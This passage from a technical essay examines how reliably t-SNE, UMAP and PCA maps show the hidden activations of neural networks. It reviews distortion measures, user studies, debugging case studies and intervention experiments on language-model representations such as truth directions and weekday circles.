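### Errors at single points

The false groups increase the stress, but stress is a single total and doesn't show which pairs are distorted. The PCA plot has a stress of 0.25 over the ten pairs of distinct activation vectors, which a user might well accept. Yet 83% of the squared error comes from two pairs, each made up of vectors with opposite answers. If we add up the errors for each vector separately, the total for 0000 is about ten times the total for 1100.

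Point-by-point displays show this on the picture itself. Martins developed one view for the total error around each dot, another for false neighbours, and a third that shows the missing neighbours of a dot the user selects. Trustworthiness also has a version for single points, which *Channel Charting* (2018), a paper on locating radio users, gives as

$$T_i(k)=1-\frac{2}{k(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}(r_{ij}-k).$$

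The overall score is the average of these values.

*Understanding Differentiable Embeddings Through Differential and Integral Geometry* (2026) derives a condition that guarantees a point's neighbourhood in the map is correct. In a test with 1,500 artificial points, the condition certified 1,208 points, all of which had correct neighbourhoods. It did not certify the 36 points with wrong neighbourhoods or another 256 with correct ones. The map in this test hardly changed the data, and a t-SNE map of a real hidden layer would be much harder to certify. The paper also tracked one point's position on the map as its input moved smoothly through the original space. With MDS the point moved smoothly too, but with t-SNE it jumped across 91% of the map's width in a single step.

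### Drawing the picture again

Rerunning a map with different seeds and settings shows which features depend on them, such as the cuts in the trefoil knot. If two clusters merge in half of the runs, the gap between them in the other half is weak evidence that they are separate in the network.

A gap between clusters that appears in every run may still be far too wide. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that changing the seed or perplexity cannot reveal how well separated the clusters are. t-SNE uses a fraction to calculate $p_{j|i}$, the probability it gives to $j$ as a neighbour of $i$. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term in the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, so the factor cancels and $p_{j|i}$ stays the same.

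Suppose each of the counting network's five vectors also had its own node, with an activation of 7.07 for that vector and 0 for the others. Every squared distance between the vectors would increase by 100. The distances would then range from 10.05 to 10.20 instead of from 1 to 2, so the vectors would be almost equally far apart. Yet at any given perplexity, t-SNE would draw the same map as before if it started from the same positions.

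Bergam and colleagues altered a dataset of measurements from 2,638 blood cells. The altered dataset had almost no separation between clusters, yet its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original one. The alteration also keeps the order of all the distances, so any given map has the same trustworthiness and continuity scores for both datasets.

Real clusters can also vanish from the map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both. They then added a single point at the overall mean, which became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed. They also mapped a language model's activity for 2,225 news articles on five topics, and adding 220 such points roughly halved the separation of the topics. They chose the added points to disrupt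 the map, so the results don't show how often ordinary inputs have this effect, but leaving out a few central inputs and redrawing the map is an easy precaution.

Checking a pattern with a second method helps only if that method makes different errors. UMAP's map of the altered blood cells also looked much like its map of the real ones, so agreement between t-SNE and UMAP is weak evidence that a wide gap is real. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that Laplacian eigenmaps, another popular method, belong to the same family as t-SNE and UMAP. PCA, metric MDS or parallel coordinates provide a more independent check. In the counting network's least-stress layout, for example, the three groups almost disappear.

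### Changing the network or the labels

An accurate picture does not show that training produced a pattern. To test whether it did, we can run the same inputs through the same network with its random starting weights and draw the result in the same way, as Rauber and colleagues did. If the classes are just as separate in that picture, the separation probably comes from the inputs. It is best to repeat the test with several sets of random weights and compare scores as well as pictures. The comparison doesn't rule out a drawing error, because the method may exaggerate the clusters in both pictures.

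Shuffling the labels shows how much agreement between classes and clusters to expect by chance. With ten classes of equal size, the neighbourhood hit of randomly labelled dots is about 10%. If one of two classes contains 90% of the inputs, the chance level is about 82%, so a score of 85% would be only slightly better than chance.

PCA and t-SNE do not use the labels, so we can shuffle the labels after drawing the picture. For LDA and other supervised methods, we have to shuffle the labels and then refit the projection, because these methods can separate points even by meaningless labels.

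### Testing the pattern in hidden space

The most direct check is to leave the picture and measure the suspected cluster in all the dimensions. One measure is the silhouette score. If $a$ is an input's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

or 0 if the input is alone in its cluster. The average over all inputs is near 1 for compact, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that touch.

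The three groups in the PCA plot of the counting network have an average silhouette of 0.59 in the picture but only 0.12 in hidden space. If we move 1000 out of its pair and put it with 1100, we get a grouping that nobody would see in the plot, but it scores 0.14 in hidden space, slightly better than the groups the plot suggests.

For a real layer, the test should use inputs that were not in the picture, as with LDA. The user can describe the cluster with a rule in hidden space, such as a maximum distance from its mean activation vector, and apply it to the new inputs. If the inputs that satisfy the rule again stand apart from the rest, the cluster is in the activations, though the network's output may not depend on it.

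### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

A strong criticism of these maps comes from biology, where each dot is a cell and the original dimensions are the activities of its genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that the maps do more harm than good, even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the listed cells that appear on only one of the two lists, was above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists have about 14 of their 30 cells in common.

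In another test, they took a UMAP map of real cells and used it to place random points spread evenly through the original space. The random points formed a structure like that of the cells. A user could run the same test with random activation vectors before trusting where the map places a new input.

Chari and Pachter also built a program that forces any data into a chosen outline, such as an elephant. On two measures of how well distances and spreads survive, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to keep. They added measures of neighbourhoods:

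| Measure, with 10 neighbours | t-SNE and UMAP | Flat PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the map that have the same cell type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Original neighbours kept on the map | 15 to 40% | Below 5% |

Lause and colleagues conclude that a cell's neighbours on the map are usually not its closest neighbours in the original data, but do come from its vicinity there. This is a good answer to the elephant example. The first row is less conclusive than it looks, because the cell types came from clustering the same data. The researchers acknowledge this, and got the same ranking of methods on simulated cells with known types.

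The two groups disagree most about the gaps between clusters. Cell types were much better separated on the maps than in the original data, and Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances computed from thousands of gene activities are a poor guide. Bergam and colleagues' proof allows a less favourable reading, because t-SNE can draw the same wide gaps when the clusters are barely separate. But they accept that the cancellation behind the proof may also filter out noise. Both sides of the biological dispute agree that the maps distort distances. Lause and colleagues would use the maps to form hypotheses and then test each one in the original data.

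Many users skip that last step. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, densities or how separate labelled classes are. Judging class separation is a common way to explain a classifier. Papers often used the two methods for the unsuitable tasks anyway, and 44% of the 136 papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Nearly all the papers also left out their settings, so the reviewers had to judge each use by the method alone. The habit may be less widespread in biology, chemistry, physics and business, where *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found PCA to be much more common than t-SNE or UMAP.

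Jeon and colleagues' approval of t-SNE for finding outliers is doubtful, because they base it on a user study in which people said which cluster a marked dot belonged to, a different task from noticing an extreme input. Bergam and colleagues tested outliers directly on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. A PCA plot separated most of the frauds from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. Bergam and colleagues also proved that no finished t-SNE map can place a single dot further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the remaining group, however extreme the input.

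### How well people read projected scatterplots

The user study was Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*. They showed 60 people plots of eight datasets, each drawn by twelve methods with all the dots in grey, and asked them to circle clusters. Precision is the share of the circled dots that belonged to the correct cluster:

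| Task | Average precision over all methods | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Circle every cluster | 69% | 89% (UMAP) |
| Circle the cluster that contains a marked dot | 67% | 86% (UMAP) |
| Circle the cluster nearest to a marked one | 32% | 44% (UMAP and NMF) |
| Circle the densest cluster | 29% | 41% (t-SNLE) |

NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) and t-SNLE (a linear relative of t-SNE) are both linear projections. The results for distance and density are very poor. The datasets had between three and eight clusters. Picking one of the other clusters at random would therefore have given a precision of roughly 28% in the third task, and picking any cluster at random would have given about 21% in the fourth.

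This study's results were mixed. People circled more of the correct cluster with PCA (74% of its dots) than with UMAP (54%), but their precision with PCA was significantly lower, at 39%. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that people compare the distances between clusters more accurately with PCA than with methods like UMAP.

The high scores for finding clusters probably overstate how well people would do with an unfamiliar hidden layer. Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose clusters were visible with at least one method. Another 20 people, who knew the number and sizes of the classes, had picked the settings that showed the clusters best. Every dataset had real clusters, so the study did not measure how often people see clusters where there are none.

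Experience seems to matter when people judge the quality of projections. Xia and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Lewis and others in which experts' judgements were fairly consistent, while novices' were very inconsistent. Lewis's group and a group led by Sedlmair also found that numerical scores may not match what people see.

Preferences are also a poor guide. Xia and colleagues' participants liked the UMAP plots best and the NMF plots least, although NMF was one of the two best methods for comparing distances. Eight of the 12 researchers Jeon and colleagues interviewed had adjusted t-SNE or UMAP settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture with well-separated clusters. Xia and colleagues report that, of the measures tested in one earlier study, the neighbourhood hit (the average share of same-class neighbours) best predicted whether people would see classes as separate.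 Adjusting a map until its classes look separate therefore amounts to raising a score that is calculated without using the hidden space.

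## Has looking at hidden activity helped people find and correct failures?

A picture of hidden activity helps with a failure if it leads the user to a fault that they would otherwise have missed or found later, and if the correction improves the network's answers on new inputs. A picture can show a real pattern in the activations without helping anyone improve the network. Many accounts describe people learning something from a map of hidden activity, but far fewer include how well people do without one.

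### The same images before and after training

In one of the most detailed accounts, Rauber and colleagues trained two networks on each of three image sets: the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN, a set of colour pictures of house numbers. One was a multilayer perceptron, in which each node receives values from the whole previous layer. The other was a convolutional network, whose early nodes each receive only a small window of the image. They ran 2,000 test images from each set through the networks and used t-SNE to map the activations, mostly from the last hidden layer. They scored the maps by neighbourhood hit, using six neighbours.

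The researchers expected an untrained perceptron to separate the MNIST digits poorly, but the neighbourhood hit of its map was 83.78%. After training it was 98.36%. A map of the raw pixels scored 89.12%, so the random weights had kept most of the separation already in the images. Training therefore added about 15 points, rather than the whole rise from the 10% or so that random labels would give.

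Training improved the maps more on the house numbers. The untrained perceptron's map scored 20.94%. After training, the map of its first hidden layer scored 52.78% and the map of its last scored 67%, while the map of the convolutional network's last hidden layer scored 85.02%.

### Dark digits and light digits

On the SVHN maps, each digit formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images for selected dots and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. This difference is unrelated to which digit an image shows, so they guessed that removing it would help the networks.

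They converted the images to greyscale, blurred them slightly and applied the Sobel operator, which measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. The edge of a digit comes out bright whether the digit is darker or lighter than its background. Then they trained the same two architectures on the edge images:

| | Perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test images | 77.38% | 93.76% |
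| Gain in accuracy with edge images | 3.96 points | 0.65 points |
| Additional test images classified correctly | 1,030 | 169 |
| Gain in neighbourhood hit | 9.06 points | 1.43 points |

The convolutional network's gain looks small because it had fewer errors to correct. The gains are about 18% and 10% of the errors on the original images.

This is better evidence than most such accounts offer, because the researchers made a prediction from what they saw and tested it on images not used in training. It is still unclear why the accuracy rose, because the edge filter also removed colour, smoothed out noise and discarded gradual changes in brightness, and any of these could have helped. A narrower test would invert the images with dark digits, so that every digit is light on dark, and change nothing else.

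The two clusters for each digit disappeared from the new maps, which Rauber and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But the filter makes dark and light digits look alike before they reach the network, so the clusters would probably have merged even if the split had never caused an error. Having several clusters per class is not a fault in itself, since the four-bit counting network has three for the even inputs and never makes a mistake.

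Rauber and colleagues say on their project page that the network learned to separate bright digits from dark ones, and they call this useless. But the network may not have learned the separation. A dark digit on a light background and the same digit with its colours reversed have opposite pixel values, so they start far apart, and the network may only have failed to bring them together. A map of the untrained network's activity, coloured by whether each digit is dark or light, would help to show whether the separation came from training.

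### Would they have found it without the map?

Nobody in the study tried to improve the SVHN networks without the maps, so we don't know what another team would have achieved with the same time and a folder of misclassified images. Other researchers also already knew that local contrast normalisation, a kind of preprocessing that adjusts each part of an image to its own average brightness and contrast, sometimes improves results on SVHN. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that nobody had justified the method by the difference between foreground and background.

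That reply is fair as far as the explanation goes. Someone scrolling through the images would soon notice that some digits are dark and others light, but not that the network keeps the two kinds apart. However, a practitioner could have raised the accuracy by copying the known method, without having any explanation.

The known method, contrast normalisation, also raises a doubt about the explanation. It leaves a dark digit darker than its background, so it doesn't remove the difference seen in the map. If it helps anyway, part of the edge filter's benefit may have come from something both methods do, such as removing uneven lighting.

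A smaller problem is that Rauber and colleagues report no repeat runs from different starting weights, which makes the size of the gains less certain. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly four points, but it could explain some of the convolutional network's 0.65-point gain.

### Errors, near-errors and a wrong label

The maps also marked each misclassified image with a triangle. In the CIFAR-10 map, the triangles gathered in the middle, where the classes overlapped most. Rauber and colleagues call this kind of area a confusion zone. Other errors were single points in the wrong cluster. A handwritten 3 that a person might also read as a 5 lay near the fives, and a photograph of a car lay among similar-looking trucks. In the SVHN map, a 9 with a dark border on its right lay near the dark twos. Knowing that the cluster contained dark twos made the mistake easier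 to explain, since the border could pass for part of a badly drawn 2.

The map of SVHN training images showed only two errors by the convolutional network. The researchers inspected both and found that one image was mislabelled. That discovery was useful, but a list of the two errors would have led to it just as quickly. Sorting the images by confidence might also find many of those in the confusion zones, because images that resemble several classes usually get low confidence scores. The researchers did not compare the two methods.

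Two other dots show the map's value more clearly. They represented training images of the digit 7 that the network classified correctly, so a list of errors would have left them out, but they lay beside the 1s, which they resembled. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the output layer had learned to compensate for a poor hidden representation, and that the network might misclassify similar 7s in future. They did not test this, and they warn against drawing conclusions from a few dots. However, the isolated dots in Duch's Wine study were a similar warning sign, and they did precede poor results on new wines.

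### Trails and maps of nodes

Rauber and colleagues followed MNIST images through the perceptron's four hidden layers by drawing a t-SNE map of each layer and connecting each image's points into a trail. They first tried starting each map from the previous one, but a later layer could then look better organised just because its map had a better start, so they started every map from the first layer's layout instead. Bundling the trails made them readable. Most of the separation between clusters was already present in the first hidden layer. The later layers tightened the clusters, and only a few trails ran from one cluster to another.

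To visualise training, Rauber and colleagues put the convolutional network's activations from six epochs, between 0 and 100, into a single t-SNE map with 12,000 dots. The trails fanned out from a disordered centre into separate classes. On the project page, they note that the trails for the digit 4 separated less well, and conclude that the network needs more training on fours. They report no test of this. The network had little room to improve, because it misclassified only about 38 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Counting how many of those were fours would be a quick first check.

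The maps of nodes, which place nodes with correlated activity close together, gave a clearer result. The researchers coloured each node by how useful it was for telling the digit 8 from other digits. The useful nodes were scattered over the map before training and grouped together after it. The comparison with the untrained network matters because nodes that respond to the same digit must be correlated to some extent.

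Node 460 in the SVHN network also gave some support to the discovery about dark and light digits. It was strongly active for dark threes on light backgrounds, which formed one of the two clusters of threes. It also responded to a 5 that looked rather like a 3 and was on a light background. This evidence doesn't depend on where t-SNE put the dots, because it comes directly from the table of activations. Rauber and colleagues propose using node maps to find classes for which a layer has no specialised nodes, but they report no correction that resulted from doing so.

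### Clear and unclear separation

Rauber and colleagues claim that if the classes are clearly separate in these maps, the classification task must be easy, but that overlapping classes do not necessarily mean the task is hard.

Their own results support the second half:

| Network and test images | Neighbourhood hit, last hidden layer | Accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 98.36% | 98.52% |
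| Convolutional network, SVHN | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| Perceptron, SVHN | 67% | 77.38% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 53.43% | 79.19% |

The CIFAR-10 map has by far the lowest neighbourhood hit, but its network is slightly more accurate than the SVHN perceptron, so ranking the four networks by their maps would put these two in the wrong order. The output layer can use directions in hidden space that the map doesn't show, as the planes in Hoyt and Owen's vehicle plots also suggested.

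The first half of the claim holds best for test images on a map made without labels. Neither the training nor t-SNE has used the labels of those images, so if the classes still separate, the class must be predictable from the activations. With training images, the claim can fail completely. If a network has memorised a set of images with random labels, its last hidden layer would probably separate the classes well, although nobody could predict the labels of new images.

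Even with test images, clear clusters don't guarantee that the network gives the right answers. Duch's Gaussian network for XOR had clear clusters, but its output was no better than guessing.

### What practitioners reported

*ActiVis* shows that Facebook found such displays worth building. The company made the tool available on its internal machine-learning platform, and more than 15 of its engineers, researchers and data scientists helped design it. The designers added the t-SNE map late, after one researcher asked for more detail than the average activation of each group and others warned that summary statistics could mislead.

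Three employees then tried the tool in one-hour sessions. After an interview and an introduction, they explored their own text classifiers while thinking aloud. An engineer whom the paper calls Bob used the model diagram to see where his model padded its inputs. He also found that some words he expected to matter produced little response in one layer. Carol, a data scientist, noticed that some texts with very different content had similar activations and that some nodes did not respond at all. She suspected that her training settings could be improved and decided to change them. The paper doesn't report whether her next model was more accurate.

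Two other stories in *ActiVis* are scenarios with invented users, written to illustrate the tool rather than report results. In one, Susan finds out why a model misclassifies questions that begin with "What is". In the other, Alice improves her ranking models after noticing many inactive nodes. The developers planned a longer study of how ActiVis affected work at Facebook, but they report no measured improvement in any model.

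The tool also makes rare failures hard to find because, by default, it shows a sample of about 1,000 examples. If a failure affects one input in 10,000, a random sample of that size has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. Users can add their own examples, but they first need some idea of what to look for.

*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021) describes a tool that plots a dot for a recurrent network's hidden activity after each word of a text. The dot's colour shows what the network would answer if the text ended there, and a line joins each text's dots in reading order. The developers tried the tool on a network with 100 hidden nodes that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. In one review, the answer jumped to strongly positive at the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, although nothing before it had praised the film.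 Another review was negative but ended by describing a different, better film, and the network classified the review as positive.

The jump at the actress's name is a plausible sign of bias, but the developers didn't need a map to find it. The same jump appears if we cut the review off after each word and list the network's answers. To test for bias, the developers could have replaced the name with others in many reviews and counted how often the answer changed. They don't report running this test or correcting the network.

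The map also gave a false impression of how far the hidden activity moved. One line suggested a large jump, but a separate chart of distances in hidden space showed that another line represented a larger one. A second network sorted Reuters news articles into five topics with 93% accuracy. Its map showed many grain and crude oil articles in the region for currency news. An ordinary table of true and predicted classes also showed this error. All these examples come from the developers, who report no trial with other users.

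The evidence for more recent tools is similar. *LayerFlow* (2025), which maps the layers of language models, was evaluated through case studies. It displays the uncertainty of each map, so that users can try another projection when the first looks unreliable. *VibE* (2025) helps users find groups of images on which a vision model does badly. Four of its six experts had previously reported only the main scores for such groups. All six valued the new charts, which made users more confident in their analysis. But people can also be confident in a wrong explanation, so the users' explanations would have to be tested on new images to show whether they were right.

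### Comparing people with and without the displays

None of the experiments below isolates the value of seeing hidden activity. That would require giving two groups of people the same network and images, and showing only one group a picture of the hidden activity. Controlled studies of any kind are scarce in this area. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review, describes user studies of low-dimensional maps as relatively rare and calls for larger ones in which people have specific goals.

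Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Layout Really Matter?*, tested whether the arrangement of images affects how well people judge a classifier. They showed people scatterplots of images, with coloured borders marking the predicted classes, and asked them to estimate the classifier's accuracy. The plots differed in how strongly they grouped the images. People's estimates were fairly good, and the layout made very little difference to them. In this task, people seem to have relied more on the images and borders than on the positions. Position may matter more when people are looking for the cause of an error.

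*DendroMap* (2022) compared two ways of arranging images by the hidden activity they produce. One was a t-SNE map fitted to a regular grid. The other, DendroMap, repeatedly merged similar groups of images and showed them as nested rectangles that the user could zoom into. Twenty students used both displays for seven tasks, with different images each time. Both displays used the same activation vectors, from layers of 512 or 1,024 nodes, so the experiment compares layouts and cannot show whether the activations were useful.

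The students were not significantly faster with either tool on any task. When they looked for groups of images that the network classified well, the groups they chose had an average accuracy of 93.2% with DendroMap and 92.2% with the grid, also not a significant difference. In the task closest to finding failures, each student searched one class's misclassified images for a likely labelling error. The researchers judged 15 of the 20 choices reasonable with DendroMap and 12 with the grid. Even in the case most favourable to DendroMap, where three students succeeded only with DendroMap and none only with the grid, chance would produce a result this one-sided a quarter of the time.

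The students' opinions of the two displays differed more than their results with them. On a seven-point scale, they rated DendroMap 6.05 for detailed analysis and the grid 5.15, a significant difference. The developers acknowledge that any hierarchical display might do as well. The grid was also a weaker comparison than an ordinary t-SNE map would have been, because forcing the dots into a grid had separated some of them from their correct neighbours.

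### Letting a program group the errors

Users can let a program find groups of similar errors, instead of looking for clusters on a map, and then work out what the images in each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people reach correct conclusions this way. Their network detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw twelve groups of 20 images and described, for each group, the kind of image on which the network did badly. All three students who saw one of the groups gave the same answer, broccoli on pizza.

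The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on comparable images of the same object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
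| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

PlaneSpot is the most relevant program here because it groups images by the activations of the network's own last hidden layer and the network's confidence. Domino uses CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's 14-point advantage could be due to chance, so the study provides little evidence that hidden activity helped.

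The study doesn't show that hidden activity is a worse guide than CLIP either, because the two programs also differ in how they form and rank their groups, and the difference between their results was not significant. The check may have favoured Domino slightly, because the researchers used CLIP to search for images that fitted the descriptions. However, they looked through the search results by hand and got similar findings with other versions of the search. All the students saw plain grids of images with the errors marked in red, and none saw a projection.

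About a third of the descriptions were correct even when the images were random errors with nothing else in common. The SVHN story, in which someone had a single good idea while looking at a map, is therefore weak evidence that the map was necessary.

Johnson and colleagues also found that a group was no more likely to reveal a real weakness when most of its images fitted one description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions from PlaneSpot and Domino. This is probably because both programs look for errors. They may pick out the misclassified photographs of broccoli on pizza, for example, and leave out the many that the network got right. A user who circles a patch of triangles on a t-SNE map can make the same mistake.

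People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each of the 40 groups from the two programs. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Case studies with one expert per dataset cannot reveal such disagreement. Several students asked to see more images, and one wanted to search the dataset to check a description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for images that contradict the user's idea.

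Newer programs can also do part of the describing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses vision-language models, which handle both images and text, to find systematic errors. In a dog-breed classifier, the method found weaknesses that the researchers had planted by altering images. It produced fewer new insights on images of military vehicles.

One step in this method, subtracting the average vector of each class from the vectors of its members, would also be useful for drawing maps. An image's class accounts for much of the variation in its activation vector or other numerical description, so a map mostly shows the classes. When *Beyond Benchmarks* applied this step to the dogs, the remaining differences formed clusters by surroundings, a possible cause of errors that the class clusters had hidden. This works only if each class appears in varied surroundings. If every photograph of one breed were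 taken on grass, the grass would be part of that breed's average, and the subtraction would remove it.

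## Can a picture of hidden activity explain a decision?

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan. On a map of the hidden activity, the applicant's dot lies among other refused applicants, most of whom live in the same district. A user could draw three different conclusions from this:

- **Position:** the applicant's activation vector is close to those of the other refused applicants.
- **Information:** someone could work out the applicant's district from the hidden activity.
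- **Use:** the network refused the loan partly because of the district.

A picture can support the claim that an applicant's hidden activity resembles that of certain other applicants, provided that the user checks that they are also neighbours in hidden space. It can also support the claim that hidden activity differs by district, if the districts still separate for applicants whose data weren't used to choose the projection. Only evidence that the network used this district information would explain the decision.

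Activations alone can't show whether a network uses the information they contain, because they don't show what the later layers do with it. To test whether the network uses it, we need an intervention, which means deliberately changing activations to see whether the output changes as predicted.

### A large node with no effect

Suppose we give the four-bit counting network a fifth hidden node, $h_5$, with an outgoing weight of zero. Its value is 10 if the first bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. This node dominates a PCA plot, where the first component accounts for 98% of the variance. The sixteen inputs form two tight groups, far apart, each with four odd and four even inputs.

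The plot correctly shows that inputs with the same first bit are close together in hidden space, and that the hidden layer contains the first bit. But we could set $h_5$ to any value without changing any answer. The node $h_4$ accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance, yet switching it on for an input with three 1s changes the output from 1 to 0.

Few trained networks have an outgoing weight of exactly zero. However, a direction in hidden space can also have no effect on the output because the weights along it cancel out, which is harder to notice.

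### Removing, shifting and swapping

To test a direction $v$ of length 1, we change the activity along it, run the remaining layers and compare the new output with the old one. If $h$ is the input's activation vector, $\mu$ the mean over the dataset and $h'$ the activation vector of another input, the main options are:

| Intervention | New activation vector |
|---|---|
| Remove the activity along $v$ | $h-vv^{\mathsf T}(h-\mu)$ |
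| Shift it by an amount $\alpha$ | $h+\alpha v$ |
| Swap in the value from another input | $h+vv^{\mathsf T}(h'-h)$ |

A circle or a curve takes up several dimensions, so $v$ becomes a matrix with one column for each.

In the original counting network, removing the first principal component changes no outputs. Removing the fourth, which has the least variance, raises the output for 0000 and 1111 from 0 to about 0.9, so the network would treat both as odd.

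Each intervention can mislead. Removing a direction may have no effect if another direction encodes the same information. A large shift can produce activation vectors that no input would produce, and the output may then change for unrelated reasons. Swapping uses a realistic value but may combine it with values that never occur alongside it. In a good experiment, researchers therefore predict which output should appear and compare the result with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction.

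For the refused loan, we could replace the district value with one from an applicant who lives elsewhere. If the network then approved the loan, we would have evidence about this particular decision, which an average over thousands of applicants would not provide. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the same direction might also encode income.

### True and false statements

Much of the recent work on interventions concerns language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, an early example, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and recorded the activity at the punctuation mark that ended each one. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements separated clearly in the first two principal components. The datasets varied little in other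 ways, which made it easier for truth to dominate the variance.

The plots could also mislead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, while those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. Someone who saw only the first plot might have labelled its axis "truth", but using that axis to judge the second set would have produced wrong answers.

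To test for use, Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from the city statements and shifted the activity along it while the model judged statements about Spanish words. They computed the direction in two ways. Logistic regression looks for the best boundary between true and false statements, and the difference of means simply points from the average false statement to the average true one. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did genuine true ones, or the reverse:

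| Model and direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 13 billion, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 70 billion, logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 70 billion, difference of means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of direction separated true Spanish statements from false ones about equally well, but in the smaller model they had very different effects on the output. A direction can therefore separate the dots well and still have little influence on the answer.

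Another result makes it harder to say what the model was using. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from probable and improbable text that contained no factual statements. Shifting activity along this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, although it was a poor guide to truth on several other datasets. They suggest the shifts had these effects because the true Spanish statements were also the more probable ones. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using such simple statements.

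Later work suggests why a model might learn such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so telling true from false helped the model predict the text that followed. The model memorised individual facts quickly and learned to separate true from false much later. This makes it more plausible that larger models use the distinction, but a one-layer model can't show that they do.

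### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts form curves instead of straight lines. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found projections in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, has both circles. But it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 therefore has the information in a convenient arrangement but can't use it for this task.

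Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better, answering 31 and 29 weekday questions correctly. Engels and colleagues moved the point for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. These models do seem to use the circle to identify the starting day.

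*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A picture that shows the days of the week in a circle might suggest a different method, in which the model adds two days by turning the point two steps around the circle.

The evidence comes from swapping activity between different kinds of question at layer 18, just over halfway through the model. When Feucht and colleagues put the activity for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Swaps into questions about months, weekdays and hours succeeded at least 40% of the time, and for months the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. In the other direction, putting the activity for "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer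 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of swaps from months into addition gave the predicted sum or the sum plus 100, and none gave a month.

They also traced the addition to 28 hidden nodes, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer. Setting these nodes to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept these nodes and set all the others in that part to zero, accuracy was still 86%.

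At the end of the question, where the model combines the two numbers, no circle of months or weekdays was reliably visible until layers 22 to 25. Layer 18 had circles, but they repeated every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers. A user looking for a circle of twelve months would have missed them.

These results don't contradict those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activity at the starting day, not where the sum appears. A model can read the starting day from a circle and then do the addition elsewhere. The two groups also studied slightly different models, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim that their mechanism exists in models other than Llama-3.1-8B.

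### Between Monday and Tuesday

Drawing a circle through seven points also leaves open what lies between them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted smooth curves through the average activation vectors for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along the curve matched differences between the model's output probabilities better than straight-line distances did, with correlations of 0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays and 0.89 versus 0.53 for months.

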